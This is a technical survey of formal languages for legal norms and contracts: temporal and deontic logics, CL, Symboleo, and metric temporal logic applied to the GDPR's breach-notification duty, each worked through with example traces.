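The remedy in section 2 is harder to express because no step can satisfy its obvious condition, G¬A ∧ A ("A is forbidden and A happens"). G¬A already implies that A is false now. Governatori therefore defines a version of ⊗, the reparation operator, for traces. ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens at some step and B happens at that step or later. He then builds the exceptions into the conditions and arrives at four formulas. The last column gives their truth values at step 1 of the disputed trace, in which A and D happen at step 1, B happens at step 2, and there is never a court order.

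| Formula | Intended meaning | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | without a court order A is forbidden, and B repairs a breach | true, because B follows A |
| N2: C → FA | with a court order, A is permitted | true, because C is false |
| N3: G¬A → G¬D | if A is forbidden, so is D | true, because A happens and so G¬A is false |
| N4: FA → FD | if A is permitted, so is D | true, because both happen |

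The formulas are also true at every later step, so they accept a trace that the lawyers considered illegal.

The formulas also rule out conduct that the act allows. If the firm had collected only personal information and destroyed it unread, N4 would be false, because A happens and D never does. A firm that obtains a court order and never uses it breaks N2. Governatori notes that N3 and N4 together make FA and FD equivalent, and calls this side effect harmless for his purposes. It seems more serious, since it makes the formulas wrong even about a firm that does exactly what section 2 asks.

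Governatori traces the paradox to defining "permitted" as "true in at least one legal state". A state in which someone has repaired a violation still counts as legal, so under this definition the repaired violation counts as permitted, and so does anything that depends on that permission. He says the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, and he conjectures that it affects every logic that defines permission this way.

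*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) applies the argument to tools for checking business processes. It too presents an example, inspired by real norms, in which LTL gives a result that conflicts with the legal understanding.

### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, object that people had begun to cite Governatori's paper against any use of temporal logic for norms. They think it shows only that one translation fails, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true". Permission to collect data doesn't mean that anyone will collect it. N3 has a similar fault, because it places no restriction on D once A has happened.

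Their own version has no operators for obligation or permission. It sorts traces into three classes:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

In a fully compliant trace, every step either has a court order or involves no collection. In a weakly compliant trace, the firm illegally collects personal information at least once, B follows each time, and the firm never collects medical information without an order. All other traces are violating.

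The disputed trace has no court order at step 1, and D happens there, so ¬C ∧ D is true and the trace is violating. The formulas also correctly classify the two cases where N1 to N4 are too strict. A firm that collects only personal information and destroys it unread is weakly compliant, and a firm with an unused court order is fully compliant.

Alechina and colleagues keep Governatori's literals to make comparison easier, but they suggest adding a time limit for destroying the data, as a real act would. They would also prefer to replace the single literal B with ¬read U destroyed, which means that nobody reads the data before the firm destroys it. A monitor could then report a breach as soon as someone reads the data. Each collected file also needs its own literals, as each complaint did. Otherwise, one occurrence of B repairs every earlier illegal collection.

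### Describing traces and deriving duties

The reply settles whether LTL can separate acceptable traces from unacceptable ones for this act. Governatori had already conceded in his conclusion that he had shown only one formalisation to fail. He also anticipated this kind of reply, writing that one could list the compliant traces and construct formulas to fit them. But people would then have done the legal reasoning themselves, he argued, and checking the traces against the formulas would be uninformative because it would always succeed.

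The last point doesn't apply to the reply by Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the act rather than from the traces of a particular system. Checking a new system against these formulas could therefore reveal an unexpected breach.

The point about legal reasoning is stronger. Section 3 makes the collection of medical information depend on a permission, but the reply's formulas refer only to the court order. Alechina and colleagues had to infer that a court order is the only source of that permission. If parliament added the customer's written consent as another source, Formal Contract Language would need one new rule, consent ⇒ [P]A, and an existing rule, [P]A ⇒ [P]D, would extend the permission to medical information. In the reply's formulas, someone would have to replace all six occurrences of C with "C or consent". An abbreviation for "has permission" would reduce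 this to one change, but a person would still have to decide how the new clause interacts with the old ones.

The verdict "violating" also doesn't identify which section was broken, though checking F(¬C ∧ D) and F(¬C ∧ A ∧ ¬FB) separately easily fixes this. Determining what the firm owes at a given step is harder. After step 1 of the disputed trace, the firm should destroy the personal information, but none of the three formulas is true exactly when it has that duty. A version of LTL with operators for the past could express the duty as "the firm has collected data illegally and has not destroyed it since". However, someone would have to write such a formula for every duty, whereas Regorous computes the duties in force from the rules. LTL therefore seems adequate for reaching a verdict on a trace, but a poor choice for working out what a party now owes and why.

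Later papers have not settled the dispute. Alechina, Logan and Dastani's survey of the field in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) treats a norm as a condition for a violation, which can concern a state, an action or a pattern over time. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) repeats the claim that LTL gives results that conflict with the natural legal reading. It also reports a milder argument, that such logics can model norms properly but would need an external oracle to identify the compliant runs. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) finds temporal logic limited when a program has to compute how the norms in force change over time.

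### Permissions as exceptions

Governatori argues that LTL cannot express permissions without F. But *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) had already added permissions to LTL without using F for them. They wanted to check the records of American blood banks against federal regulations. One regulation requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as specified in another, which exempts donations of source plasma.

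In their logic, each rule has a number and a label, o for an obligation or p for a permission. No trace can violate a permission, and a permission matters only when another rule refers to it. Whenever a rule's condition is true, the checker annotates that step with the rule's consequence, whether or not the blood bank complies. A plasma donation therefore gets the annotation "2: no test", which blocks rule 1, while any other donation gets "1: test". A further rule, that any required test must use a screening kit, can refer to this duty to test even if the bank never does the test.

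The privacy act fits this scheme well. In simplified notation:

- 1.o: unless rule 2 gives A ⇒ ¬A
- 2.p: C ⇒ A
- 3.o: unless rule 2 gives A ⇒ ¬D

The disputed trace contains no court order, so rule 2 produces no annotation. Rules 1 and 3 both apply at step 1, and the firm breaks both. The firm's permission depends on the condition of rule 2, not on whether it collects anything, which avoids the paradox. However, the logic has no reparations, so it would still report a breach of rule 1 after the firm had destroyed the data.

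References between rules can make checking slow. Dinesh and colleagues speed it up by assuming that each reference can be resolved with a single instance of the rule it refers to, as they found in the blood bank regulations. Their prototype covered 12 sentences of these regulations and checked 1,000 randomly generated donations in 130 seconds and 10,000 in about 17 minutes. These tests used single states of the database, so they don't show how well the method handles long traces.

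### Separate languages for norms and checks

A different solution is to write the duties in a dedicated language and use LTL only to check the resulting system. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) does this with a language called còir. Each còir norm has an activation condition, an end condition, a goal the agents must achieve or avoid and, for obligations, a deadline. A monitor tracks which norms are active and records violations, which can activate further norms.

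One example is a sea guard with drones, helicopters and boats. When an unauthorised boat enters a restricted area, a member of the guard must intercept it within three time steps. If nobody does, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires a member to report to headquarters within another three steps.

Gasparini and colleagues also tried a variant that required exactly one member to intercept the boat. They used LTL to test whether a drone and a helicopter intercepting the same boat would always count as a violation. The model checker found a counterexample in which the drone starts first and fulfils the obligation at once, so the norm is no longer active when the helicopter joins in. To get the intended meaning, the drafter needs an obligation to intercept and a separate prohibition on more than one agent doing so. In this test, `violated(2)` is an ordinary literal that the monitor sets, so the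 LTL formula can refer to a violation without defining one.

The main drawback is running time. With three guard members, two unauthorised boats and all the norms, the model checker explored 870,165 states in 25 hours. Shortening both deadlines from three steps to one reduced this to 75,245 states and 16 minutes.

Chesani and colleagues connect LTL to SCIFF, a system for checking events against rules. A SCIFF rule links events that have happened to *expectations* about which other events should or should not happen, and when. A rule can require, for example, that event b follows event a within ten time units, with no event c in between. A trace complies if it fulfils every expectation in some consistent set that satisfies the rules.

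They prove that every LTL formula has a SCIFF translation that accepts the same traces. The translation breaks the formula into clauses about the initial state, the next step or some later step, and then turns each clause into a rule. Applying it to the reply's formula for weak compliance would in effect create, at step 1 of the disputed trace, an expectation that the firm destroys the personal information at some point and another that it does not collect medical information at that step. The firm fulfils the first and violates the second.

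These expectations are closer to a list of what the firm owes than a bare verdict is. But the translated program may never terminate, even though compliance with an LTL formula is decidable. Chesani and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using a smaller part of LTL or assuming that traces are finite. They also say they ignore normative concepts such as obligations and duties. A SCIFF rule can offer alternatives, such as "the firm does not collect the data, or it destroys them later", but either one makes the trace compliant, so the rule loses the order that ⊗ preserves.

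## Two contract languages: CL and Symboleo

*A Formal Language for Electronic Contracts*, by Prisacariu and Schneider, introduced CL, and later papers revised it. CL attaches each remedy to its duty, which preserves the order between the two. Symboleo, a newer language from the University of Ottawa, can instead let the injured party decide whether to claim a remedy.

### Clauses about actions

CL's duties apply to actions, such as paying, and not to states, such as having paid. In the main clauses below, a is an action, and C and D are clauses:

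| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `O_C(a)` | a is obligatory now; if it doesn't happen, C applies from the next step |
| `F_C(a)` | a is forbidden now; if it happens, C applies from the next step |
| `P(a)` | a is permitted now |
| `[a]C` | if a happens now, C applies from the next step |
| `C ∧ D` | both clauses apply |

The subscript C is the reparation. It can be any clause, so it can contain a duty with its own reparation, much like a ⊗ chain. If the drafter leaves out C, nothing can repair a breach.

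Actions can be compound. *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts* (Prisacariu and Schneider, 2011) gives the examples of lowering one's internet traffic and then paying, paying in either euros or dollars, and drinking and driving at the same time. The operators for sequence, choice and simultaneous action work as follows:

- `O_C(a ; b)` requires a now and b at the next step. If a doesn't happen, C applies and the bearer no longer owes b.
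- `O_C(a + b)` requires at least one of the two, and C applies only if neither happens. `F_C(a + b)` forbids both.
- `O_C(a & b)` requires both in the same step. `F_C(a & b)` forbids only the combination, so someone may drink, or drive, but not both at once.

CL also has a repetition operator, `*`, but allows it only in conditions, because a duty to pay any number of times, including zero, would require nothing.

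Every action takes exactly one step, and a duty must be met at the step where it is in force. A reparation begins one step later, so it comes too late for the rule about encrypting emailed client records, as it does in Rong and Ding's logic. Prisacariu and Schneider say that this timing rules out problems such as the gentle murder but departs from the wording of the original examples.

### Running a clause on a trace

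*Automatic Conflict Detection on Contracts* (Fenech, Pace and Schneider) translates an airline's luggage rule. A traveller who checks in must have luggage within the weight limit, or else pay extra:

`[checkIn] O_{O(pay)}(withinWeightLimit)`

To run a clause on a trace, a program calculates after each step which clause remains to be satisfied. For a traveller with a heavy suitcase, the result is:

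| Step | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | traveller checks in | `O_{O(pay)}(withinWeightLimit)` |
| 2 | suitcase is over the limit | `O(pay)` |
| 3 | traveller pays | nothing |

If the traveller doesn't pay at step 3, what remains is ⊥, a clause that no later action can satisfy.

As written, the clause applies only to someone who checks in at the first step. If the traveller buys a coffee first, the condition `[checkIn]` fails and the clause doesn't limit the suitcase's weight. In their longer example, Fenech and colleagues avoid this by putting `[1*]`, which means "after any number of steps", in front of such clauses.

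### Finding conflicts automatically

The same calculation can find clauses that clash, before anyone acts on the contract. Suppose a supplier must phone a customer who has just complained, but must not phone one who has just opted out of calls:

`[complain]O(phone) ∧ [optOut]F(phone)`

The program tries every combination of actions at the first step. After a complaint alone, `O(phone)` remains, and after an opt-out alone, `F(phone)` remains. If the customer complains and opts out in one message, both formulas remain, and the supplier will break one of them whatever it does. The program then does the same from each new state. When it reaches a formula it has already reached before, it reuses the existing state, so the search always ends.

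Fenech and colleagues define four kinds of conflict:

- an action is both obligatory and forbidden
- an action is both permitted and forbidden
- two actions that exclude each other, such as going east and going west, are both obligatory
- one of two such actions is permitted and the other is obligatory

They prove that their method finds every conflict in a CL contract and reports no false ones. The proof covers only the CL formulas, so a mistake in translating the contract into CL can still hide a conflict or create a false one.

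Fenech and colleagues tested the tool CLAN on a ten-clause contract between an airline and the ground crew that runs its check-in desk. One clause obliges the crew, once the desk has opened, to issue a boarding pass to any passenger with correct details. Another forbids issuing boarding passes after the desk has closed. CLAN detected that the two clauses conflict when a passenger turns up after closing time, so the researchers limited the first duty to the period before closing. CLAN also reported a conflict when the desk closes just as a passenger presents correct details, which they fixed by declaring the two actions mutually exclusive. They consider automatic repair impractical because there are many ways to remove a conflict and most would make no sense to the parties.

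CLAN reports the conflict between the two boarding-pass clauses even though both have a fine as their reparation. The 2006 logic behind ⊗ would not have detected it, because in that logic a norm with a reparation never conflicts with another norm. CL's approach is more useful to a drafter, who presumably did not intend the crew to pay a fine for every late passenger.

The fine also shows a weakness in CL, because a single fine satisfies both reparations if the airline and the crew breach the contract at the same step. One of the clauses binds the airline, which must send the passenger list, and the others bind the crew, but the reparation is `O(fine)` in every case. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) extends CL so that each obligation, permission and prohibition can name the individuals concerned.

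### Adding clock time

The crew must open the desk two hours before the flight and close it 20 minutes before. In CL, Fenech and colleagues had to turn these times into actions, `2hBefore` and `20mBefore`, and add constraints to keep them in the right order. Prisacariu and Schneider acknowledge that CL must be extended to express actions with a duration, such as working for three hours, or with an amount, such as depositing $100.

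A sales contract shows what is missing. In his dissertation, *Contract Formalisation and Modular Implementation of Domain-Specific Languages*, Hvitved uses the sale of a €200 printer. The buyer owes half the price on receipt and the other half within 30 days of delivery. If the buyer misses that deadline, an additional fine of 10% is due within 14 days. His translation of these terms into CL is:

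`[deliver](O(payFirstHalf) ∧ O_{O(payFine)}(paySecondHalf))`

Both halves are now due at the step after delivery. The formula also seems to let the buyer keep €100, because paying the fine satisfies the reparation and no obligation remains. To prevent this, the reparation would have to be `O(paySecondHalf & payFine)`.

C-O Diagrams, a graphical language, keep the attached reparation and add a time limit. Each clause is a box containing the agent, a condition, the time limit, the duty and a reference to its reparation. In an example from *Conformance Verification of Normative Specifications using C-O Diagrams* (Díaz, Llana and colleagues, 2012), the winner of an online auction has three days to pay by credit card or PayPal. The seller then has 14 days to send the item. If it doesn't arrive in time, the auction service must refund the buyer within seven days and may penalise the seller.

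A program translates the boxes into *timed automata*, which are state diagrams with clocks. Each state lists the clauses that the parties have violated or satisfied so far. Three of the traces that Díaz and colleagues analyse are:

| What happens | Listed as violated | Listed as satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays in 3 days, seller ships 8 days later | none | payment, shipment |
| Buyer pays in 2 days, seller doesn't ship, service refunds after 19 days | none | payment, refund, shipment |
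| Buyer pays in 3 days, seller doesn't ship, service doesn't refund | shipment | payment |

Díaz and colleagues call the first two traces *good* because no violation is left unrepaired, but only the first is also *clean*, because nobody violated anything. Good and clean correspond to weak and strong compliance. In the second trace, shipment counts as satisfied even though the seller sent nothing and someone else paid the buyer back. In the third, the list omits the auction service's failure to refund, although the explanation assigns that violation to the final state. Someone using the list to settle a dispute would blame the wrong party, or at least only one of the two at fault.

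They call a contract consistent if some trace is good and clean and the parties can meet every obligation and prohibition without any violation. Taken literally, the second condition would make every contract with a reparation inconsistent, because a reparation, such as a refund, is owed only after a breach. They apply the condition only to the payment and the shipment, which is clearly the intended meaning.

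Timed dyadic deontic logic, by Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), puts intervals directly on the norms. In their example, a customer must collect a parcel at home between three and five days after ordering. Otherwise a postal worker leaves a notice, and the customer must collect it from a post office within seven days. The customer may return the goods within 30 days. They write:

`(O[3,5](collectAtHome) ▷ O(collect |[0,7] notice)) ; P[0,30](return)`

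The symbol ▷ introduces the reparation, whose clock starts when the customer violates the first duty. The clock for returns starts when the customer collects the parcel. If the customer misses the home delivery, finds a notice on day 5 and collects the parcel on day 18, the violation occurs on day 12.

The logic evaluates duties and rights separately. For example, a customer who collects goods on day 3 has until day 33 to return them. Returning them on day 37 breaks no duty, but it does not exercise the right to return either. To make a late return a violation, the drafter needs a stricter kind of permission that forbids the act outside its interval. The logic also lacks one of CL's strengths because it does not allow two actions at the same time.

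*On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2022) discusses other choices that timing raises, including duration, discharge and failed attempts. *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) uses a model with two kinds of norm, *persistent* ones, which continue after the contract leaves the state where they arose, and *ephemeral* ones, which lapse at that point. For example, a subscriber's duty to pay an outstanding bill should persist after cancellation, but the provider's duty to keep the line working should lapse.

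### Who is to blame

Hvitved compared eight approaches to formal contracts against 16 requirements. CL meets seven of the requirements, including a formal semantics, reparations and monitoring. It has no way to name the parties, state a fixed date or assign blame. Only two of the eight approaches deal with blame, both partially.

With Felix Klaedtke and Eugen Zălinescu, Hvitved developed a language whose monitor attributes every breach to one or more parties. If the seller hasn't delivered the printer by the agreed date, the seller is to blame. Blame is harder to assign for the second instalment, because the contract allows for late payment. Hvitved counts only *fundamental breaches*, violations from which the contract cannot recover. If the printer arrives on day 0 and the buyer misses the second payment on day 30, there is no breach yet. If the extra 14 days also pass without payment, the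 contract has no further remedy, and the buyer is to blame.

This rule gives a clear verdict for every missed deadline, and the blame for each part of a contract determines the blame for the whole. But a buyer who pays late and also pays the fine gets the same verdict as one who pays on time, so the rule doesn't distinguish weak from strong compliance.

The language also excludes contracts in which blame would be ambiguous. If Bob and Alice must ensure that at least one of them performs an action by noon, and neither does, the blame could fall on both, either or neither. Hvitved considers such contracts too rare to justify choosing among these answers, but the commentary *Who's to Blame?* questions whether they are rare, citing people who enter a contract with a partner. Many legal systems hold such partners jointly liable, so blaming both would be a reasonable default.

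A party may do everything it can and still fail to meet an obligation. If a courier brings the printer and the buyer refuses to open the door, a log of successful actions shows only that no delivery took place. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) uses a separate trace for each party to record the actions that party attempted or enabled. An action succeeds only if it appears in both traces at the same step. By comparing the traces, a monitor can detect that the seller tried to deliver and the buyer did not cooperate.

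### Breach as a source of power

All of these languages make the remedy follow automatically from the breach. Daskalopulu argues in *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* that real contracts more often give the other party a *power* in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense, meaning the legal ability to change what someone owes. Her main example involves a pizza, although her work grew out of a study of long-term engineering contracts, such as those for natural gas.

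Peter orders a pizza from Susan at 7 pm for £13.95. She promises to deliver it within half an hour or take £1 off the bill. If the pizza arrives at 7:45, Peter owes £12.95. This remedy is automatic and only reduces what Peter owes, so it does not give Susan a new duty.

If no pizza arrives, the consequences depend on the legal status of the term that Susan broke. If it is a *condition*, Peter can claim damages and declare the contract void, so he no longer has to pay. If it is a *warranty*, he can claim damages but remains bound by his own duties. Daskalopulu first models the damages as a duty that Susan owes as soon as she fails to deliver. She then corrects this, because Susan's failure more accurately gives Peter the power to create that duty. Her general pattern is:

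`O_x Y → [not x : Y] Pow_z R`

In words, if x must bring about Y and does not, z gains the power to bring about the legal relation R. Whether R comes into force depends on z.

She draws a contract as a diagram in which each state shows the duties in force and each arrow shows an act or a failure to act. The notation is informal and doesn't specify which duties carry over from one state to the next. A single diagram for the whole contract would also become large if many duties could change independently.

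### Obligations as state machines

Symboleo avoids this growth by giving each obligation and each power a small state diagram of its own. *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*, by Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues, defines an obligation as a duty of a debtor towards a creditor. It has a *consequent*, which the debtor must bring about, and an *antecedent*, which must hold first. A separate *trigger* can create the obligation during the contract. According to the documentation of the *Symboleo IDE*, the program for writing specifications, the form is:

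`name: trigger -> O(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)`

In simplified form, an obligation can be in these states:

| State | When the obligation enters it |
|---|---|
| Created | its trigger comes true, or the contract starts |
| In effect | its antecedent holds |
| Suspended | a party uses a power to suspend it |
| Fulfilled | the debtor brings about the consequent |
| Violated | the debtor misses the deadline |
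| Cancelled | a party uses a power to cancel it or to end the contract |

Some obligations survive the end of the contract, such as a duty to keep information confidential for another six months. A power goes through similar stages. A trigger creates it, its antecedent brings it into effect, and its holder can then use it to create, change, suspend or cancel obligations and other powers.

Parvizimosaed and colleagues use a sale of meat by an Argentinian producer to a Canadian supermarket chain. If the seller breaks its duty to deliver, the buyer may gain the power to end the contract or ask for compensation. With invented deadlines, a short version could be:

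```
deliver:    O(seller, buyer, true, delivered by day 30)
pay:        O(buyer, seller, delivered, paid within 10 days)
terminate:  deliver violated -> P(buyer, seller, true, contract ended)
compensate: deliver violated -> P(buyer, seller, true, seller owes compensation)
```

Suppose the ship reaches Halifax three days late:

| Day | Event | Duty to deliver | Duty to pay | Buyer's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
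| 0 | contract starts | in effect | created | none |
| 30 | deadline passes | violated | created | terminate, compensate |
| 33 | meat arrives | violated | in effect | terminate, compensate |
| 35 | buyer claims compensation | violated | in effect | terminate |

On day 35 the seller acquires a duty to compensate. This duty has its own state diagram, and the seller could violate it too. If the buyer had claimed nothing, the seller would owe nothing for the delay, but the seller's violation would remain on record.

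This version mistakenly lets the buyer terminate even after the meat arrives, so on day 36 the buyer could end the contract, cancel its own duty to pay and keep the meat. To prevent this, the drafter has to make the power to terminate expire when the buyer accepts the goods, or let the duty to pay survive termination.

### Checking a specification and generating a program

Symboleo has two tools for finding such mistakes. SymboleoCC runs test cases, so a lawyer can describe a course of events and compare the resulting states with what the parties expect. SymboleoPC, described in *SYMBOLEOPC* (Parvizimosaed, Roveri and colleagues, 2024), translates the specification for the model checker nuXmv. The user states a property in LTL or its branching-time counterpart CTL, and nuXmv either confirms it or returns a trace that violates it.

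For the meat sale, one useful property is that nobody can cancel the duty to pay once the meat has arrived:

`AG(delivered → AG ¬(pay cancelled))`

AG means "at every step of every future". The short version above fails this test, and the counterexample would be a trace in which the meat arrives and the buyer then terminates. Parvizimosaed and colleagues give a more general example, AG(contract_starts → EF contract_ends), where EF means "in some future, now or later". The formula checks that a contract that has started can always still end.

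Symboleo's own rules handle lengths of time, such as the 10 days for payment, using the Event Calculus, a logic for deriving what holds at a given time from the events so far.

There is still little evidence that Symboleo is practical. Its designers drew on dozens of real contracts and consulted lawyers during a six-year project, but the paper demonstrates the language on two contracts inspired by real ones, the meat sale and one for trading electricity. These examples show that Symboleo can represent contracts from different fields, but not how many errors its tools would find in contracts that lawyers have already reviewed.

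A specification is also a template for a *smart contract*, a program that monitors a contract and can carry out parts of it, such as releasing a payment. Rasti (2022), a master's thesis on Symboleo, lists Ethereum and Hyperledger Fabric among the most popular platforms for such programs. Both are blockchains, shared records that no single party can secretly alter. In a smart contract, a power could become a function that only its holder may call. Deadlines are harder to handle, because a program on a blockchain typically runs only when someone sends it a transaction. If nobody does so on day 30, the program won't detect the violation until someone next uses it.

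Writing the specification remains the main obstacle. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) reports that Symboleo's grammar has about 70 rules and describes early experiments in having language models write specifications. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) presents an online tool for writing specifications and generating programs from them. It also describes a partly automatic method for certain kinds of standard contract. A modeller translates the standard text by hand. Someone then writes the changes for a particular deal in a restricted form of ordinary language, and a program converts these into valid changes to the specification. This seems sensible, since the modeller does the difficult translation only once for many contracts and an expert can check it thoroughly.

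### Automatic remedies and remedies on request

CTL can express the difference between the two kinds of remedy. Let `late` be true at the step when the delivery deadline passes unmet, and `owes` when the seller owes compensation:

- Automatic reparation: `AG(late → AF owes)`
- Power to claim: `AG(late → EF owes)`

AF means "in every future, now or later". An automatic reparation requires that the seller come to owe compensation whatever anyone does, while a power requires only that this happen in at least one future, namely one where the buyer makes a claim.

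CL can represent part of this, because a reparation can be any clause:

`O_{P(claim) ∧ [claim]O(compensate)}(deliver)`

If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer may make a claim, and a claim obliges the seller to pay compensation. As written, the clause gives the buyer only one step in which to claim, though a repeated condition could fix this. If the buyer doesn't claim in that step, no obligation remains, and the clause counts as satisfied even though the seller never delivered. Ending the contract is harder to express, because one CL clause cannot cancel another. The drafter would have to add "as long as nobody has terminated" to every other clause, as Fenech and colleagues did for the closing of the check-in desk.

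Powers also complicate weak compliance. If the buyer never makes a claim, the violation remains unrepaired, but the seller has no unfulfilled duty to repair it. A monitor that reports only "repaired" or "unrepaired" would treat this seller like one that refused to pay a valid claim. It needs a third verdict for violations that the injured party has chosen not to pursue.

Termination should usually be a power. If late delivery ended the contract automatically, a seller who had found a better price elsewhere could escape the sale by delivering late. For small fixed sums, such as the £1 off the pizza, an automatic remedy is simpler and saves the injured party from having to claim. It also works when that party doesn't know about the breach and so wouldn't know to exercise a power. A customer whose supplier has leaked her data, for example, can't claim anything until she learns of the leak, so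 the contract or the law has to require the supplier to tell her.

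## The GDPR's data-breach notice in metric temporal logic

European law already requires organisations to report data leaks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *controller*, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must report most breaches to a public authority. The duty is in Article 33(1), part of the regulation's *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, and it has these parts:

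| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | a personal data breach of which the controller becomes aware |
| Clock | starts when the controller becomes aware, which may be long after the breach |
| Exception | the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms |
| Deadline | "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" |
| Extra duty | a notice sent after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay |

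The duty to notify seems to be perdurant, since a rule about late notices would make little sense if the duty ended at the deadline. The duty to give reasons is not always a contrary-to-duty obligation, because of the words "where feasible". A controller that could not have reported within 72 hours has broken no duty but must still give reasons. Nothing in the article makes the reasons a reparation. They help the authority judge whether the delay was justified.

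### The proposed change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the duty. The deadline would become 96 hours, and a controller would have to notify the authority only of a breach "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The European Data Protection Board supports both changes in its statement *Digital Omnibus*.

The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), it includes the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position. In late November 2026 the change was not yet law, so the 72-hour rule still applied.

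In a formal version of the article, the new deadline would change one number, but the new threshold would also change the result when nobody has assessed the risk. At present the controller must notify unless risk is unlikely, so a program can presume the duty from the breach until someone establishes the exception. Under the proposal, the controller would have to notify only if the risk is high, so a program given a breach and no risk assessment would find no duty. A controller that never assessed its breaches would then pass every check. To prevent this, the rules would need a separate duty to assess each breach.

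### Time bounds and data

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) extends linear temporal logic by letting temporal operators have time limits ("metric") and letting formulas refer to particular people, files or breaches ("first-order"). *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) notes that earlier work on checking policies in running systems mostly lacked first-order features or severely restricted them. Without them, a modeller needs a separate literal for each breach, as for each complaint in the telecommunications code.

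*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) uses a version of metric temporal logic with English keywords. A log is a sequence of time-points, each with a timestamp and a set of events. Events have arguments, so `aware(c, b)` can mean that controller c becomes aware of breach b. ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY correspond to G and F in linear temporal logic, and ONCE means "now or at some earlier time-point". With time limits in hours, EVENTUALLY[0,72] means "now or within the next 72 hours", and ONCE(72,∞) means "more than 72 hours ago".

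The duty to notify can then be written as follows:

```
N1: ALWAYS FORALL c, b.
      aware(c, b) IMPLIES
      EVENTUALLY[0,72] (notify(c, b) OR low_risk(c, b))
```

`low_risk(c, b)` means that the controller records an assessment that the breach is unlikely to result in a risk. The formula gives the controller 72 hours either to notify the authority or to record this assessment. It is non-preemptive, because EVENTUALLY does not count anything done before the controller became aware of the breach. It also leaves out "where feasible", so a controller that misses the deadline violates N1 even when the delay was excusable.

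The rule on late notices looks backwards from the notice:

```
N2: ALWAYS FORALL c, b.
      (notify(c, b) AND ONCE(72,∞) aware(c, b)
       AND NOT ONCE(0,∞) notify(c, b))
      IMPLIES reasons(c, b)
```

In words, if a controller sends its first notice about a breach more than 72 hours after becoming aware of it, the notice must come with reasons for the delay. The third condition limits the rule to first notices. Article 33 lets a controller provide information in phases, so a controller that reports on time and adds details on day five doesn't have to give reasons for a delay.

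Neither formula expresses that the controller still owes the notice after 72 hours. That takes a version of N1 without the time limit:

```
N3: ALWAYS FORALL c, b.
      aware(c, b) IMPLIES
      EVENTUALLY (notify(c, b) OR low_risk(c, b))
```

### Three logs

In each of these logs, a controller becomes aware of a breach at hour 0 and records no assessment of low risk:

- Log 1: the controller notifies the authority at hour 60.
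- Log 2: the controller notifies the authority at hour 80 and gives reasons.
- Log 3: the only later entry is a routine backup at hour 90.

| Log | N1: notice within 72 hours | N2: reasons if late | N3: notice at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met at hour 60 | doesn't apply | met at hour 60 |
| 2 | violated | met at hour 80 | met at hour 80 |
| 3 | violated | doesn't apply | still open |

The backup is unrelated to the breach, but its timestamp proves that the 72 hours have passed. Any entry after the deadline is enough in MFOTL, whereas in the complaint case someone had to insert the end of the second working day into the trace as a separate event. If log 3 had stopped at hour 50, N1 would still be open. A monitor with a clock can report the violation as soon as the 72 hours are over, without waiting for the backup.

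No finite log can prove a violation of N3, because without a deadline the controller could still send the notice later. With N1, a finite log is enough, since no later event can undo a missed deadline. No finite log can prove that a controller complies in general with any of the three formulas, because they all start with ALWAYS and the controller could fail to report a future breach.

The formulas also yield too few violations when a controller never notifies the authority. If the controller in log 2 had given no reasons, it would have violated both N1 and N2, while the controller in log 3, which told the authority nothing, violates only N1. Ranking controllers by their number of violations would make the silent one look more compliant. An organisation could correct this by adding a second deadline of its own, for example by counting another violation if it still hasn't sent the notice after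 a week. The law gives no figure for this second deadline, only the requirement to avoid undue delay.

### Sending the notice before time runs out

A monitor reports the violation at hour 72, which is too late to prevent it. The enforcer that Hublet and colleagues propose observes the system's events and can command the system to *suppress* an action or to *cause* one. It also has a clock, and it can send commands either in response to an event or without one.

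In their introductory example, the enforcer only needs to suppress actions. An application may use someone's data only if that person has consented, so the enforcer blocks any use without earlier consent. For a breach notice, as for the acknowledgement of a complaint, the enforcer must be able to cause the required action.

In their method, experts specify which events the enforcer can observe, cause or suppress. For Article 33 a sensible choice seems to be the following:

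| Event | What the enforcer can do | Why it should not be able to do more |
|---|---|---|
| `aware` | observe | by suppressing it, the enforcer could meet N1 by keeping breaches off the record |
| `low_risk` | observe | by causing it, the enforcer could meet N1 by declaring every breach harmless |
| `notify` | observe, cause | by suppressing it, the enforcer could meet N2 by blocking late notices that lack reasons |
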